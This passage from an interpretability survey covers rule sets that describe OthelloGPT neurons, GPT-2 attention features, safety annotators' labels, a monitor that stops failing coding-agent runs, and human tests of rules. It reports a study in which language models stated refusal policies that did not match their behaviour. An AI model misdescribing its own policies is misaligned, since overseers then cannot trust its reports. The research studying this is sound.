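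## Experiments that describe single neurons by rules

Researchers also use rule sets to describe when a single unit inside a network, called a *neuron*, is active. We can choose a cut-off for the neuron's output, or *activation*, and call the neuron "on" above it. We can then look for a rule set that gives a "yes" exactly when the neuron is on.

The board game Othello shows how describing neurons by rules differs from describing a policy by rules. A player moves by placing a piece on an empty square so that a line of the opponent's pieces lies between it and another of the player's own pieces. The captured line then changes colour. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters that learned to predict the next move from random legal games. Because the games are random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability, and more than 99% of the moves OthelloGPT predicts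 are legal. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, count 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each consisting of an empty square, one or more of the opponent's pieces and one of the player's own. A rule set with one rule per pattern describes OthelloGPT's policy almost perfectly, and anyone who knows the game could write it without looking inside the network. Rules for neurons are meant to explain how the network detects the patterns, which this rule set does not.

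The approach goes back to *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which searched for formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" that match single neurons in networks for images and sentences. The paper scored each formula by dividing the number of inputs where the formula is true and the neuron is active by the number where at least one of these holds. On images, allowing ten concepts per formula instead of one raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still a poor match.

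### From a neuron to a rule set

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe each neuron with 320 predicates, five for each of the 64 squares. Three record whether the square is "mine" (held by the player to move), "theirs" or empty, one records whether the last move was there, and one records whether the last move flipped a piece there. Earlier work had shown that "mine" and "theirs" suit this network better than "black" and "white". From the end of layer 4 onwards, a simple linear classifier can read the "mine" and "theirs" labels from the network's internal signals with over 99% accuracy, but it gets more than 20% of the "black" and "white" labels wrong.

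The method has five steps:

1. Record the neuron's activation in every position of 6,000 games.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the activation from at most four questions. Each leaf predicts the average activation of the positions that reach it.
3. Divide the leaves into "on" and "off" with Otsu's method, which picks the cut-off that leaves the least variation within the two groups.
4. Turn each path to an "on" leaf into a rule.
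5. Merge conditions that concern the same square.

One pattern that Singh and colleagues look for is a diagonal on which C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, so that a move to C0 captures D1. Suppose a neuron's tree has these five leaves, with activations invented for the example:

| Path | Average activation |
|---|---|
| C0 not empty | 0.1 |
| C0 empty, D1 not theirs | 0.1 |
| C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 theirs | 0.3 |
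| C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 not theirs, E2 empty | 0.2 |
| C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 not theirs, E2 not empty | 2.4 |

Otsu's method puts the cut-off between 0.3 and 2.4, so only the last path becomes a rule. The last two of its four literals rule out E2 being theirs or empty, so E2 must be mine. The rule therefore simplifies to "C0 empty AND D1 theirs AND E2 mine", which a player would recognize at once.

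The rules depend on the cut-off above which a neuron's activation counts as "on". Singh and colleagues also trained trees to predict "on" or "off" directly, with the cut-off at 10% of the neuron's highest activation. For images, Mu and Andreas counted only the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that a formula based on only the highest activations describes a small part of what a neuron does. For example, if a neuron responds strongly to a diagonal and weakly to a row, a high cut-off gives rules that omit the row.

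### How many neurons the trees describe

Singh and colleagues measured the fit of each tree by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}$$

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation in position i, âᵢ is the tree's prediction and ā is the average activation. A perfect tree scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. In layer 5, the sixth of eight, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had a tree with R² above 0.7. The best-described neurons were concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where the network works out which moves are legal. The earlier layers mostly reconstruct the board.

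A score of 0.7 is a modest standard, since it leaves up to 30% of the variation unexplained. The score also applies to the tree's numerical predictions, not to the rule set, which no longer distinguishes strong activations from moderate ones. In a stricter test, Lin and colleagues had started from the known patterns and found 610 neurons that matched a group of patterns for a single move with an F1 score above 0.99.

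A tree can fit well and still use the wrong squares if the squares are correlated. Singh and colleagues therefore compared the predicates in each tree with the ones that the neuron's input weights respond to most strongly. The trees matched the weights better than sparse linear regression and the rule learner RIPPER did.

### Disabling the neurons that match a rule

Even a perfect fit shows only a correlation, because a neuron could track a diagonal exactly without affecting the rest of the network. To test whether the network uses these neurons, Singh and colleagues changed the neurons' activations and observed the effect on the network's predictions.

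They first replaced every neuron whose tree had an R² above 0.7 with that tree, across whole groups of layers. OthelloGPT still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed each at its average activation, accuracy fell sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute to predicting legal moves.

In a finer test, Singh and colleagues checked whether a neuron matters for the particular pattern in its rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns of three squares that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column, both equally far from the centre of the board. They randomly picked one as the target and the other as the control. They then set every neuron whose rules matched the target to zero, in positions from 500 games that contained only the target or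 only the control. If these neurons simply promoted the square regardless of the pattern, the model's predictions would worsen equally in both kinds of position.

| Effect on the legal move | Target, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | Target, 48 outer squares | Control, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 5.7 points | 3.1 points | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
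| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Fell below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their target pattern than for the control. In their summary, Singh and colleagues report a difference of about 5 to 10 times, but that figure covers only the 48 outer squares, which they analysed separately after finding weaker results near the centre. Across all 60 squares, large drops in the move's probability were three to four times as common for the target as for the control, and the average drop was less than twice as big. In about 70% of target positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways to detect that the move is legal.

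The share of correct predictions fell only from 99.996% to 99.4%, but this measure can miss large changes in a move's probability. If ten moves are legal and each has a probability of 10%, halving the probability of one still leaves it far more likely than any illegal move.

Disabling a neuron tests its rule in only one direction, but one can also activate the neuron when the rule is false. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this with a smaller network that plays on a 6 × 6 board. Zhang replaced each layer's neurons with a larger set of units, called *features*, only a few of which are usually active at once. One feature was on when the last move was to square 32, and another when it was to square 18. After a move to 32, Zhang swapped the two features' activations. The probability of a move that would be legal only after 18 rose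 from 0.05% to 14.1%, and the probability of the two moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance, because the predictions changed to what the rules implied. However, Zhang's six main experiments all used positions from a single game.

### Why the rules for neurons do not add up to a policy

A neuron's rule set describes when the neuron is on, but not how it affects the output. When Lin and colleagues disabled single pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the matching move fell by 1.5% on average. Disabling the same kind of neuron in layer 7 raised it by 15%. Those layer 7 neurons lower the probability of legal moves, perhaps to keep the probabilities even. Someone who read only the rule "C0 empty AND D1 theirs AND E2 mine" would expect the opposite effect.

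A neuron's rule can also be wrong about the game while the network's final answer is right. Neuron 421 in layer 1 follows the rule

- A4 was just played AND B4 not empty AND C4 not empty

and pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This is often correct, because a move to A4 can capture the pieces in that line. But the neuron also fires when B4 or C4 is "mine", and its push is then a mistake. Lin and colleagues found that later layers correct it. An auditor who took the neuron's rule for the network's view of the board would predict errors that the network does not make.

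In Zhang's network, switching off one well-described feature at one step even raised the total probability of legal moves, from 75% to 91%.

To describe a whole policy through its neurons, one would need to know the rules and effect of every important unit, then check that together they make the same decisions as the network. In the networks from the previous section, the units combine in this way by design. Singh and colleagues' replacement test is a step towards this for an ordinary network, but it left the attention layers, layer 7 and all the poorly described neurons in place, and it used the trees' numerical outputs instead of the on/off rules. Lin and colleagues proposed the more complete test of rebuilding OthelloGPT by hand from the rules.

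### Neurons that resist short rules

Some neurons may follow rules that are too long for the method. Capturing three pieces involves five squares, so the full pattern has five literals, but a tree with four questions can use only four. Other neurons depend on information that is not in any of the 320 predicates, such as the number of moves the players have made. Lin and colleagues found "clock neurons" that respond mainly to this number.

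A missing predicate can also make a neuron's concepts look less related than they are. Mu and Andreas found a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but their data had no label for vertical rails. Still, when they inspected 128 neurons by hand, they judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

One explanation for such mixtures is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. Zhang's features are meant to separate the concepts. With about 700 predicates and trees of up to ten questions, 58.1% of the features in the first layer had an F1 score above 0.99. One of them was on as long as nobody had played square 22 or square 27. The share fell with every layer, to 1.8% in the last. Zhang estimated that the last layer needs about 800 features to keep the network's accuracy,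 and only two of those scored above 0.99. Another 492 scored above 0.90, but most last-layer rules with such scores came from trees too complicated to read.

Zhang attributes the better fits to the separation of concepts. That may be right, but the trees were also deeper than Singh and colleagues' and had more than twice as many predicates. F1 and R² also measure different things. More powerful models helped little. Combining 100 trees raised about 13% of the features to at least 0.90, but a similar share stayed below 0.90 with either method, which suggests that the predicates were inadequate.

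A search can fail to find a short rule even when one exists. Mu and Andreas's search keeps only the ten best partial formulas at each step, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that it can miss the best formula. But some of the computation may not consist of short rules. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) proposed a rule-based account of how OthelloGPT works out which pieces flip, and then disproved it. Maar calls this mild evidence against single neurons following readable rules, since the test covered only one specific set of rules.

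### From Othello to language

Othello suits this method unusually well because every fact about the board is a combination of a few hundred yes-or-no predicates, which a short program can compute without error. Lin and colleagues also doubt that OthelloGPT is typical of language models. It is very large for such a simple game, so it has room to memorize many separate rules that a network with less spare capacity might have to combine.

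*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) also uses rules to describe features in GPT-2 small. The features come from the attention layers, which combine information from different places in a text. Each rule has two conditions, one on an earlier position and one on the current position. For example, one feature is active at "then" if "If" occurred earlier. A feature's description is a list of such rules joined by "or", so it is a DNF rule set of width two. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, but the fit was worse in higher layers.

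In the first layer, the predicates are words or parts of words. In later layers they are other learned features, whose meaning someone has to work out first. A rule may also need more than two conditions. For example, a feature might respond to a Canadian city followed by "speaks" unless the city is Montreal, which requires a negated condition. Friedman and colleagues found signs of such exceptions in more than a quarter of the first-layer features. A few features depended on which of two words occurred more often, and comparing counts can require a very long rule set, as with the committee vote in an earlier section.

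Their test was also easier than predicting activations in ordinary text. For each feature, they used the 100 passages with the highest activations and 100 random passages where it was off, which left out weak activations. Using equal numbers also understates how many of the rules' positive predictions would be wrong in ordinary text. Suppose a feature is on for one word in 1,000, and its rules fire on all of those words and on 1% of the others. Then 99% of the rules' positive predictions are correct in a balanced sample, but only about 9% are correct in ordinary text.

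## Rule sets fitted to the recorded behaviour of annotators and language-model agents

Describing neurons requires access to a network's internals, and most methods for extracting policies require a system that can respond to new situations. Sometimes only a record of past behaviour is available, such as labels from a group of people or logs from a software agent. A rule set fitted to such a record can still be informative, but it is harder to test because it may be impossible to question the people or rerun the agent.

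### Annotator Policy Models

Companies train and test language models on texts that annotators, human or machine, have labelled as safe or unsafe. Annotators often disagree. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and chatbot answers, each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of the texts. Annotators may disagree because one of them misunderstood the task, because the safety policy is unclear, or because they have different values. These causes call for different remedies, but a majority vote doesn't show which one led to the disagreement.

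Oesterling and colleagues therefore fit a separate rule set, called an Annotator Policy Model, to each annotator's labels. They build its predicates in three steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the words and phrases in each BeaverTails text that bear on safety.
2. A program removes near-duplicates and groups the rest, and GPT-4o names each group. "Bullets" and "gunpowder", for example, become "ammunition". This leaves 483 concepts.
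3. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, compares every text with every concept. The closest concepts count as present, about ten per text on average.

Column generation then finds the rules. A text counts as safe unless a rule fires, and the rules contain no negations. This excludes rules such as "unsafe if the text does not mention food", which might fit the data by accident. If an absence matters, it gets its own predicate, so "model refuses" is not defined as the negation of "model complies".

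The rule set for GPT-4o on the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails has twelve rules. Three of them are single concepts: "weaponry", "explosives and explosive devices" and "evasion techniques". The rule that fires most often, on 15.9% of the texts, is "substances AND drug consumption methods".

### How many unsafe labels the rules miss

Oesterling and colleagues report how often each rule set gives the same label as its annotator on new texts. They call this accuracy, but for an individual annotator it is the same measure as fidelity in earlier sections. They also report the true-positive rate, the share of the annotator's "unsafe" labels that the rules reproduce. They used the same 483 concepts to describe WildGuardMix, a second collection of prompts and answers.

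| Annotator | BeaverTails: same label | BeaverTails: unsafe labels found | WildGuardMix: same label | WildGuardMix: unsafe labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 78% | 76% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 75% | 77% | 62% |
| Qwen2-7B | 71% | 53% | 79% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 47% | 80% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 72% | 77% | 55% |
| Labels supplied with the dataset | 91% | 88% | 77% | 62% |

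The work's summary reports accuracy above 80% on the language models' labels, but the rule sets reach 80% in only four of the ten cases. The low true-positive rates are a bigger problem. On WildGuardMix, the rules for Qwen2-7B match its labels on 79% of the texts but miss 52% of the texts it labels unsafe. Those misses cannot exceed the 21% of texts where the rules and the model differ, so Qwen2-7B labelled at most about 40% of the texts unsafe. An empty rule set, which labels everything safe, would therefore have matched at least about 60% of its labels.

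These rules cover about half of what Qwen2-7B labels unsafe. The gap is easy to overlook because the rule set defaults to "safe" when no rule matches.

A model that adds up graded evidence can flag more unsafe texts if its cut-off is lowered, but this also produces more false alarms. Oesterling and colleagues also fitted such a model, a weighted sum of the concepts with no negative weights. On BeaverTails, the rule sets did about as well as the weighted sums at the same rate of false alarms. The low figures therefore seem to come mainly from the concepts and the labels, not from the use of rules.

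### Comparing two annotators

Because all the rule sets use the same concepts, a reader can compare two annotators by listing the rules that appear in only one of their sets. Oesterling and colleagues tested this by instructing GPT-4o to act as "Alice", who treats weapons as safe, and as "Bob", who treats drugs as safe, then fitting a model to each one's labels. The concepts that appeared only in Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those that appeared only in Bob's all concerned weapons.

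This shows that the method can recover a large, clean difference between two topics that the vocabulary covers well. Differences between real annotators are less tidy, as the published rule sets for GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B on BeaverTails illustrate. Eight of GPT-4o's twelve rules are missing from Qwen3-4B's nine. But two of the eight are "substances AND drug consumption methods" and "death and mortality AND drug consumption methods", and Qwen3-4B's broader rule "drug consumption methods" fires on every text that either of them covers. Only the other six can fire on a text that Qwen3-4B's rules classify as safe. Comparing the literals is enough to establish this because the rule sets are monotone.

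Even a rule that passes this check may not reflect a difference between the annotators. GPT-4o's rule "weaponry" has no counterpart in the rule set for Qwen3-4B, but "weaponry" has the second-largest weight of all the concepts in the weighted sum fitted to the same Qwen3-4B labels. Qwen3-4B's rule set misses 53% of its unsafe labels, probably including those on weapons, so the lack of a "weaponry" rule is weak evidence that Qwen3-4B tolerates talk of weapons.

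### Testing the rules on edited texts

If a rule gives an annotator's real reason, removing one of its concepts from a text should change the annotator's label. Oesterling and colleagues took texts that an annotator had called unsafe, identified the concepts behind the fitted model's "unsafe" prediction, and had GPT-4o edit each text as little as possible to change that prediction to "safe". The annotator then labelled the edited text, and in most cases the new label matched the model's prediction. Rule sets matched better than weighted sums for the GPT annotators, while weighted sums matched better for the Qwen annotators.

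GPT-4o made some sensible edits, such as replacing a dangerous item with a harmless one or leaving out the names of chemicals. In other cases, it left the content unchanged and added a note saying the content was fictional.

The test is more demanding than agreement on recorded texts, but it has two limitations. First, making a text about bombs harmless will usually change the annotator's label whatever the rules are. A useful control would remove an equally prominent concept that appears in no rule and check whether the label stays the same. Second, the test starts from texts on which a rule fired, so it cannot reveal missing rules. Finding those would require starting from texts that the annotator labels unsafe but the rules classify as safe.

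### What the rules showed about 123 human raters

DICES is a set of 350 conversations with a chatbot in which users try to provoke unsafe answers. The same 123 people rated every conversation, giving 43,050 ratings. The raters had to judge only the chatbot's replies, so Oesterling and colleagues made a new list of concepts that distinguishes the user from the chatbot, with entries such as "user: asks for advice" and "model: asks a follow-up question". The language model Qwen3-4B labelled each conversation with the concepts it contained.

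They fitted a rule set to each person's ratings and compared it with one fitted to the labels of safety experts. Three patterns stood out:

- Some raters called a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful and the chatbot had replied safely. They had apparently rated the whole conversation.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
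- Some objected to friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics, which could encourage the user to continue.

The first is a mistake that clearer instructions could prevent. The other two concern cases the safety policy did not settle, and the raters' view is at least defensible.

Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rule sets to the majority vote within groups of raters. Compared with older raters, Millennials had a unique rule that combined false claims presented as true, a kind and empathetic chatbot, and a change of subject. It fired on a conversation in which the user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot, after some encouraging words about nature, asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. To check such rules, they took the conversations that group A called unsafe and group B called safe, and measured how many of them A's unique rules explain:

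$$\frac{\text{those where a unique rule of A fires and no shared rule does}}{\text{all conversations that A calls unsafe and B calls safe}}$$

The unique rules fired on many of these conversations. Where they did not, as with white raters, they often redescribed conversations that both groups had called unsafe. The measure would be more informative on held-out conversations, because a rule fitted to a group's labels will tend to fire on the conversations that group labelled unsafe in the same data.

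With 350 conversations, there is a real risk that some rules fit by chance. Suppose there were 100 concepts and each rule set had five rules of width three. By the sample bound from the section on learning, even a rule set that matched all 350 labels could have an error rate of up to 18% on new conversations. One unique rule for college-educated raters has four conditions and is illustrated by a single conversation, in which the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Oesterling and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of the weighted sums by refitting them to 1,000 random samples of the data. Refitting the rule sets in the same way would show how often each rule reappears.

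One proposal is to add the unique rules of underrepresented groups to the rule set for the majority vote, so that the combined policy covers what each group considers harmful. No rule can classify a text as safe, so the added rules can only cause more texts to be classified as unsafe, which doesn't help a group that finds the majority too strict.

### Learn then Bet

A rule set can also predict how a recorded process will end. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a coding agent, a language model that repairs software by reading files, editing them and running tests in up to several hundred steps. Many runs fail, and a failing run costs as much as a successful one. The researchers wanted rules for identifying a failing run early enough to stop it.

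Their predicates describe what has happened in the run up to the current step, so the rules have the memory that present-tense predicates lack (see the section on mathematical limits). A language model proposed events to look for, such as tool errors, repeated actions and edits. A program then turned these into predicates with different thresholds and time windows, for example "at least 2 tool errors in the first 20 steps". This produced 2,678 predicates, or 5,356 with their negations. Fixed code can compute all of them, unlike the concepts of an Annotator Policy Model.

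A good rule set fires at most steps of a failing run and at fewer steps of a successful one. For each successful run, Chen and colleagues take the highest value that the running average of firings reaches from step 50 onwards, and for each failed run the lowest. They then look for the rule set with the widest gap between the two groups, ignoring the worst 10% of successful runs and the worst 60% of failed ones. The search allows up to eight rules of width eight or less and works by trial and error:

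1. Start with a random set of one-literal rules.
2. Pick a run that keeps the gap small, and a step in it where the rules wrongly fire or wrongly stay silent.
3. Generate small edits that might correct that step by adding or deleting one rule or one literal.
4. Measure the gap on all the training runs for each edited rule set. Usually continue from the best one, but a quarter of the time from a random one, so that the search does not get stuck.

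After 20 searches of 10,000 rounds each, the best rule set had seven rules. In simplified form, they fire if

- at least 8 failed actions in the last 50 steps were repeats, OR
- the agent expressed difficulty in each of 8 consecutive steps, the last of them 8 steps ago, OR
- at least 2 failed actions in the last 5 steps were repeats, OR
- it is not the case that the 5 steps ending 8 steps ago had at most 2 tool errors, OR
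- the agent had made fewer than 3 edits by 8 steps ago, OR
- fewer than 32 failed actions had been repeats by 2 steps ago, AND the first 50 steps had fewer than 2 repeated actions, OR
- the first 20 steps had at least 2 tool errors, AND at most 2 tests failed in the last 16 steps, AND fewer than 8 failed in the first 50.

Anyone can check these conditions against a log, but some of them are odd as signs of failure. The sixth rule fires when the agent has *not* been repeating itself, although repetition is a sign of failure in the first and third. The fourth fires in the first 12 steps of every run, whatever the agent does, because it negates a condition on a five-step window that is incomplete until step 13, and the program treats conditions on incomplete windows as false. The search favours any rule that widens the gap on the training runs, whether or not it describes a plausible symptom.

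### From firings to a decision to stop

A single firing does not stop a run. Chen and colleagues accumulate evidence with the formula

$$E_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\lambda}}$$

where Xₛ is 1 if any rule fires at step s and 0 otherwise. The reference rate p is 0.78, halfway between the two edges of the gap at 0.68 and 0.88, and λ is about 0.328. The formula gives the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and keeps betting that the rules will fire at more than 78% of steps. The run ends if this wealth reaches 100 between steps 50 and 500. If the rules' average chance of firing in a successful run stays at or below 78%, the wealth reaches 100 with a probability of at most 1%.

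With these settings, each step multiplies the evidence by about 1.065 if the rules fire and by about 0.768 if they do not. It therefore takes about four steps with a firing to offset one without. Even if the rules fire at every step, the evidence does not pass 100 until step 73, so no run can end earlier.

Two of the published cases ended at step 73. In one, the agent kept retrying an edit to text that was not in the file, and the unmonitored run later failed. In the other, the agent had already changed the file permissions as required, and the unmonitored run succeeded. The rules had fired at all 73 steps of both runs, so the evidence from them was identical.

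### Results on 120 runs

The test used a small model, Ministral 3 8B, on 300 repair tasks from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Chen and colleagues learned the rules from 180 complete runs and applied them to the other 120, knowing how each of those would have ended.

| | Would have failed | Would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 29 | 3 |
| Allowed to continue | 69 | 19 |

Stopping these runs saved 34.46% of the tokens, the units of text that determine the cost. Of the 88 runs that continued, 19 succeeded (21.59%), compared with 22 of 120 (18.33%) without the monitor. Fewer tasks were solved despite the higher success rate, because the monitor stopped three of the 22 runs that would have succeeded. It also let 69 of the 98 failures continue, which is not surprising because the search could ignore 60% of them.

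The reported false-positive rate of 13.64% represents 3 of 22 successful runs, so the exact 95% confidence interval extends from about 3% to 35%. The improvement in precision is just as uncertain, because stopping 32 of the 120 runs at random would stop three or fewer successful runs about one time in ten. The results also compare the monitor only with no monitor. A simple limit on the number of steps would save tokens too, and might have done as well.

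Chen and colleagues prove limits on both kinds of error and check the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. The proofs rest on two assumptions. The first, exchangeability within each class, means that the next run that would succeed is statistically like the earlier successful runs, and likewise for failures. This is plausible when one benchmark is split at random, but it would not hold for a new agent or a new kind of task. The second, stability, means that replacing some training runs with others rarely changes the rules' average firing rates by much.

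The limits are also loose for a sample of this size. With 34 successful runs in the training data, the simpler version of the bound cannot guarantee a false-positive rate below about 36% at 95% confidence, even with perfect stability. The 13.64% was therefore observed in one experiment and is not a guaranteed rate.

### Rules that a model states about itself

With a language model, there seems to be an easier way to get rules, which is to ask for them. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models about their policies for 45 categories of harmful request. Five questions covered each model's default, its conditions for refusing and for complying, the effect of framing (such as a fictional setting), and a one-sentence summary. Another model then sorted the answers into four types. Three of them translate directly into rules for refusing:

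- *Absolute*: refuse if the request is in the category.
- *Conditional*: refuse if the request is in the category AND does not meet a stated condition, such as an educational purpose.
- *Adaptive*: refuse if the request is in the category AND does not meet the condition, OR is in the category AND lacks the right framing.

The fourth type, *opaque*, is for answers too vague to test. Mittal then gave the models harmful requests in new conversations and measured how often their behaviour matched their stated rules.

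| Model | Absolute | Conditional | Adaptive | Opaque | Consistency with stated rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it always refuses requests for religious proselytizing, but it complied with all ten such requests, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The four models gave the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories. The most consistent model, o4-mini, was also the only one to give opaque answers, and it declined to describe its policy for some categories.

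All the violations in the audit came from one benchmark of clearly harmful requests, for which all three types of rule predict a refusal. The audit therefore shows that models comply more often than they say they do, but it barely tests whether they apply the exceptions they state.

Its labels also have weaknesses. Most came from a search for 48 refusal phrases, and a reply with substantial content and none of those phrases counted as compliance. Some requests were in other languages, where a polite refusal might contain no phrase on the list. DeepSeek-V3.1, which sorted the rules, was also one of the four models tested, although Mittal describes it as external. When GPT-4o repeated the sorting, it agreed in 86.7% of cases, and most disagreements concerned o4-mini.

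Rules that a model states can cover requests nobody has recorded, but the model may not follow them. Inferred rules fit at least part of the recorded behaviour but may miss whole topics, so each kind is a useful check on the other. If Qwen3-4B stated that it treats discussions of weapons as unsafe, an analyst would have a reason to question the lack of a "weaponry" rule among the inferred rules and to test the model on new texts.

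### Compiling a written policy into predicates

An organization can turn a written policy into a program that makes its decisions. Mazza and Levi (2026) do this in *SCOPE*, where each predicate is a question that a small language model answers, and ordinary Python code combines the answers. They argue that Boolean rules are too restrictive for real policies, which may involve counting, or asking a question only if an earlier answer makes it relevant. In one of their four tasks, a support agent must pass a customer who has raised the same unresolved request at least three times to a human. A rule set over a fixed list of predicates would need a literal for every possible pair of matching messages.

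When the weakest of three small models answered the questions, the programs were right in 82 to 87% of cases on three tasks, compared with 56 to 60% when the same model received the whole policy at once. On the customer-support task, the program was right in 82% of cases, while a checklist of yes-or-no questions and a weighted list of rules were each right in 58%. This supports the argument about counting, although neither the checklist nor the weighted list was a DNF rule set.

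Mazza and Levi also test the predicates one at a time. A predicate can diverge from the clause it is supposed to represent, perhaps because its wording leaves out an exception. During development, a strong model looks at the inputs each predicate receives and writes new cases on which the predicate and the clause might give different results. Other generated cases test the whole program. Without these generated cases, accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points on three tasks and stayed the same on the customer-support task.

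A new case is added to the training data only if a "teacher" model, applying the full policy, gives it the same label as the model that wrote the case. Claude Opus 4.8 filled both roles, so it may misread a clause the same way in each. The final tests used human labels, which would reveal such errors only for the kinds of cases included in those tests.

### When the predicates come from another model

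An Annotator Policy Model uses concept labels that another model assigns and the annotators never see. Errors in these labels can look like differences in the annotators' policies.

Suppose two annotators both consider any offer to sell drugs unsafe, but only the first knows the slang names for drugs. The labelling model also fails to detect the slang, so it doesn't tag those texts with the concept "drugs". The rule "drugs" then matches the second annotator's labels perfectly. The first annotator has also marked the slang texts as unsafe, and the learner has to fit those labels using the concepts that were tagged, perhaps with the rule "informal language AND money". Comparing the two rule sets would wrongly suggest that the first annotator objects to informal talk about money, when the two annotators have the same policy and differ in which words they recognise.

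Oesterling and colleagues keep the concepts factual partly to prevent such confusion. Using the same concept labels for everyone helps, since two annotators with identical annotations get identical rules, but not when one annotator notices something that the other annotator and the labelling model both miss.

The concepts also describe a text less reliably than their names suggest. "Weaponry" is on when a text's embedding is close to the embedding of that word, relative to the other 482 concepts. Sparsemax, which sets the cut-off, always leaves at least one concept on, so a text unrelated to safety, such as a cake recipe, still gets a safety concept. On WildGuardMix, the rule sets for both GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B contain the single-concept rule "vaccination", which fires on 0.5% of the texts. Those texts may contain false claims about vaccines, or they may be about something else whose embedding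 is close to that of "vaccination". A reader cannot tell which from the rule alone, so the rule does not show that either model considers vaccination unsafe.

Random labelling errors would mostly blur the rules, and more data would help. Systematic errors are worse because a learner can pick up the patterns they create. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examined concept labels that several vision-language models had assigned to images. The errors correlated with the internal activity of the network that the concepts were supposed to explain. This correlation did not appear when 40% of the labels were flipped at random for comparison. The evidence concerns images, but there is no obvious reason to expect text labels to be less prone to such errors.

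Social scientists face a similar problem when a language model labels their texts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares two groups twice, once with reference labels and once with a model's labels, and checks whether the conclusion changes. One could check rules fitted to annotators in the same way, by having people label the concepts in a sample of texts and refitting the rules. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead estimates how reliable each machine-made label is and accounts for that in training.

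The coding-agent monitor mostly avoids the problem because fixed code computes its predicates, and anyone can rerun that code. But the predicates are cruder. For example, the monitor judges whether the agent is in difficulty by checking for listed phrases such as "stuck" and "confused". In Mazza and Levi's programs, a model evaluates the predicates, but its answers are part of the system that makes the decision. A wrong answer can therefore cause a wrong decision, but it does not misdescribe someone else's policy.

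The easiest way to check a difference between annotators' rules is to read the texts that the differing rule matches. If a rule appears in only one annotator's rule set and matches 0.5% of 10,000 texts, a person can read those 50 texts in about an hour and see whether they really contain the concepts in the rule.

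## Experiments with people who read and follow the rules

Most of the work described so far treats a rule set as readable if it has few rules and few literals. Whether people can use the rules also depends on the task. A warehouse worker might have to follow the delivery robot's three rules by hand, and a visitor might want to predict whether the robot will stop. An engineer might look for a mistake in the rules, and a safety officer might need to notice that they ignore speed. Someone who does well at one of these tasks may do badly at another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, therefore argue that users' behaviour, rather than model builders' intuition, should define what counts as interpretable.

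### Following a rule

Skirzyński and colleagues tested whether people could follow the rules that AI-Interpret had extracted for the planning game. They presented the rules as flowcharts of questions about a hidden place, with each path ending in "Click it" or "Don't click it". In each of the first three experiments, people recruited online played ten rounds of one version of the game, with or without the flowchart.

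The main measure was how often a player's clicks agreed with the rules:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_{\text{consistent}}}{n_{\text{consistent}} + n_{\text{inconsistent}}}$$

If a player revealed fewer places than the rules required, the missing clicks counted as inconsistent. The other measure, expected score, was the total of the amounts revealed on the best route minus the cost of the clicks. The table gives medians.

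| Where the largest amounts are | Players | Agreement without flowchart | Agreement with flowchart | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of the routes | 157 | 46.6% | 74.1% | 33.25 | 36.80 |
| Beginning of the routes | 146 | 44.7% | 65.7% | 22.85 | 24.45 |
| Equally large everywhere | 119 | 33.5% | 54.0% | 4.00 | 6.20 |

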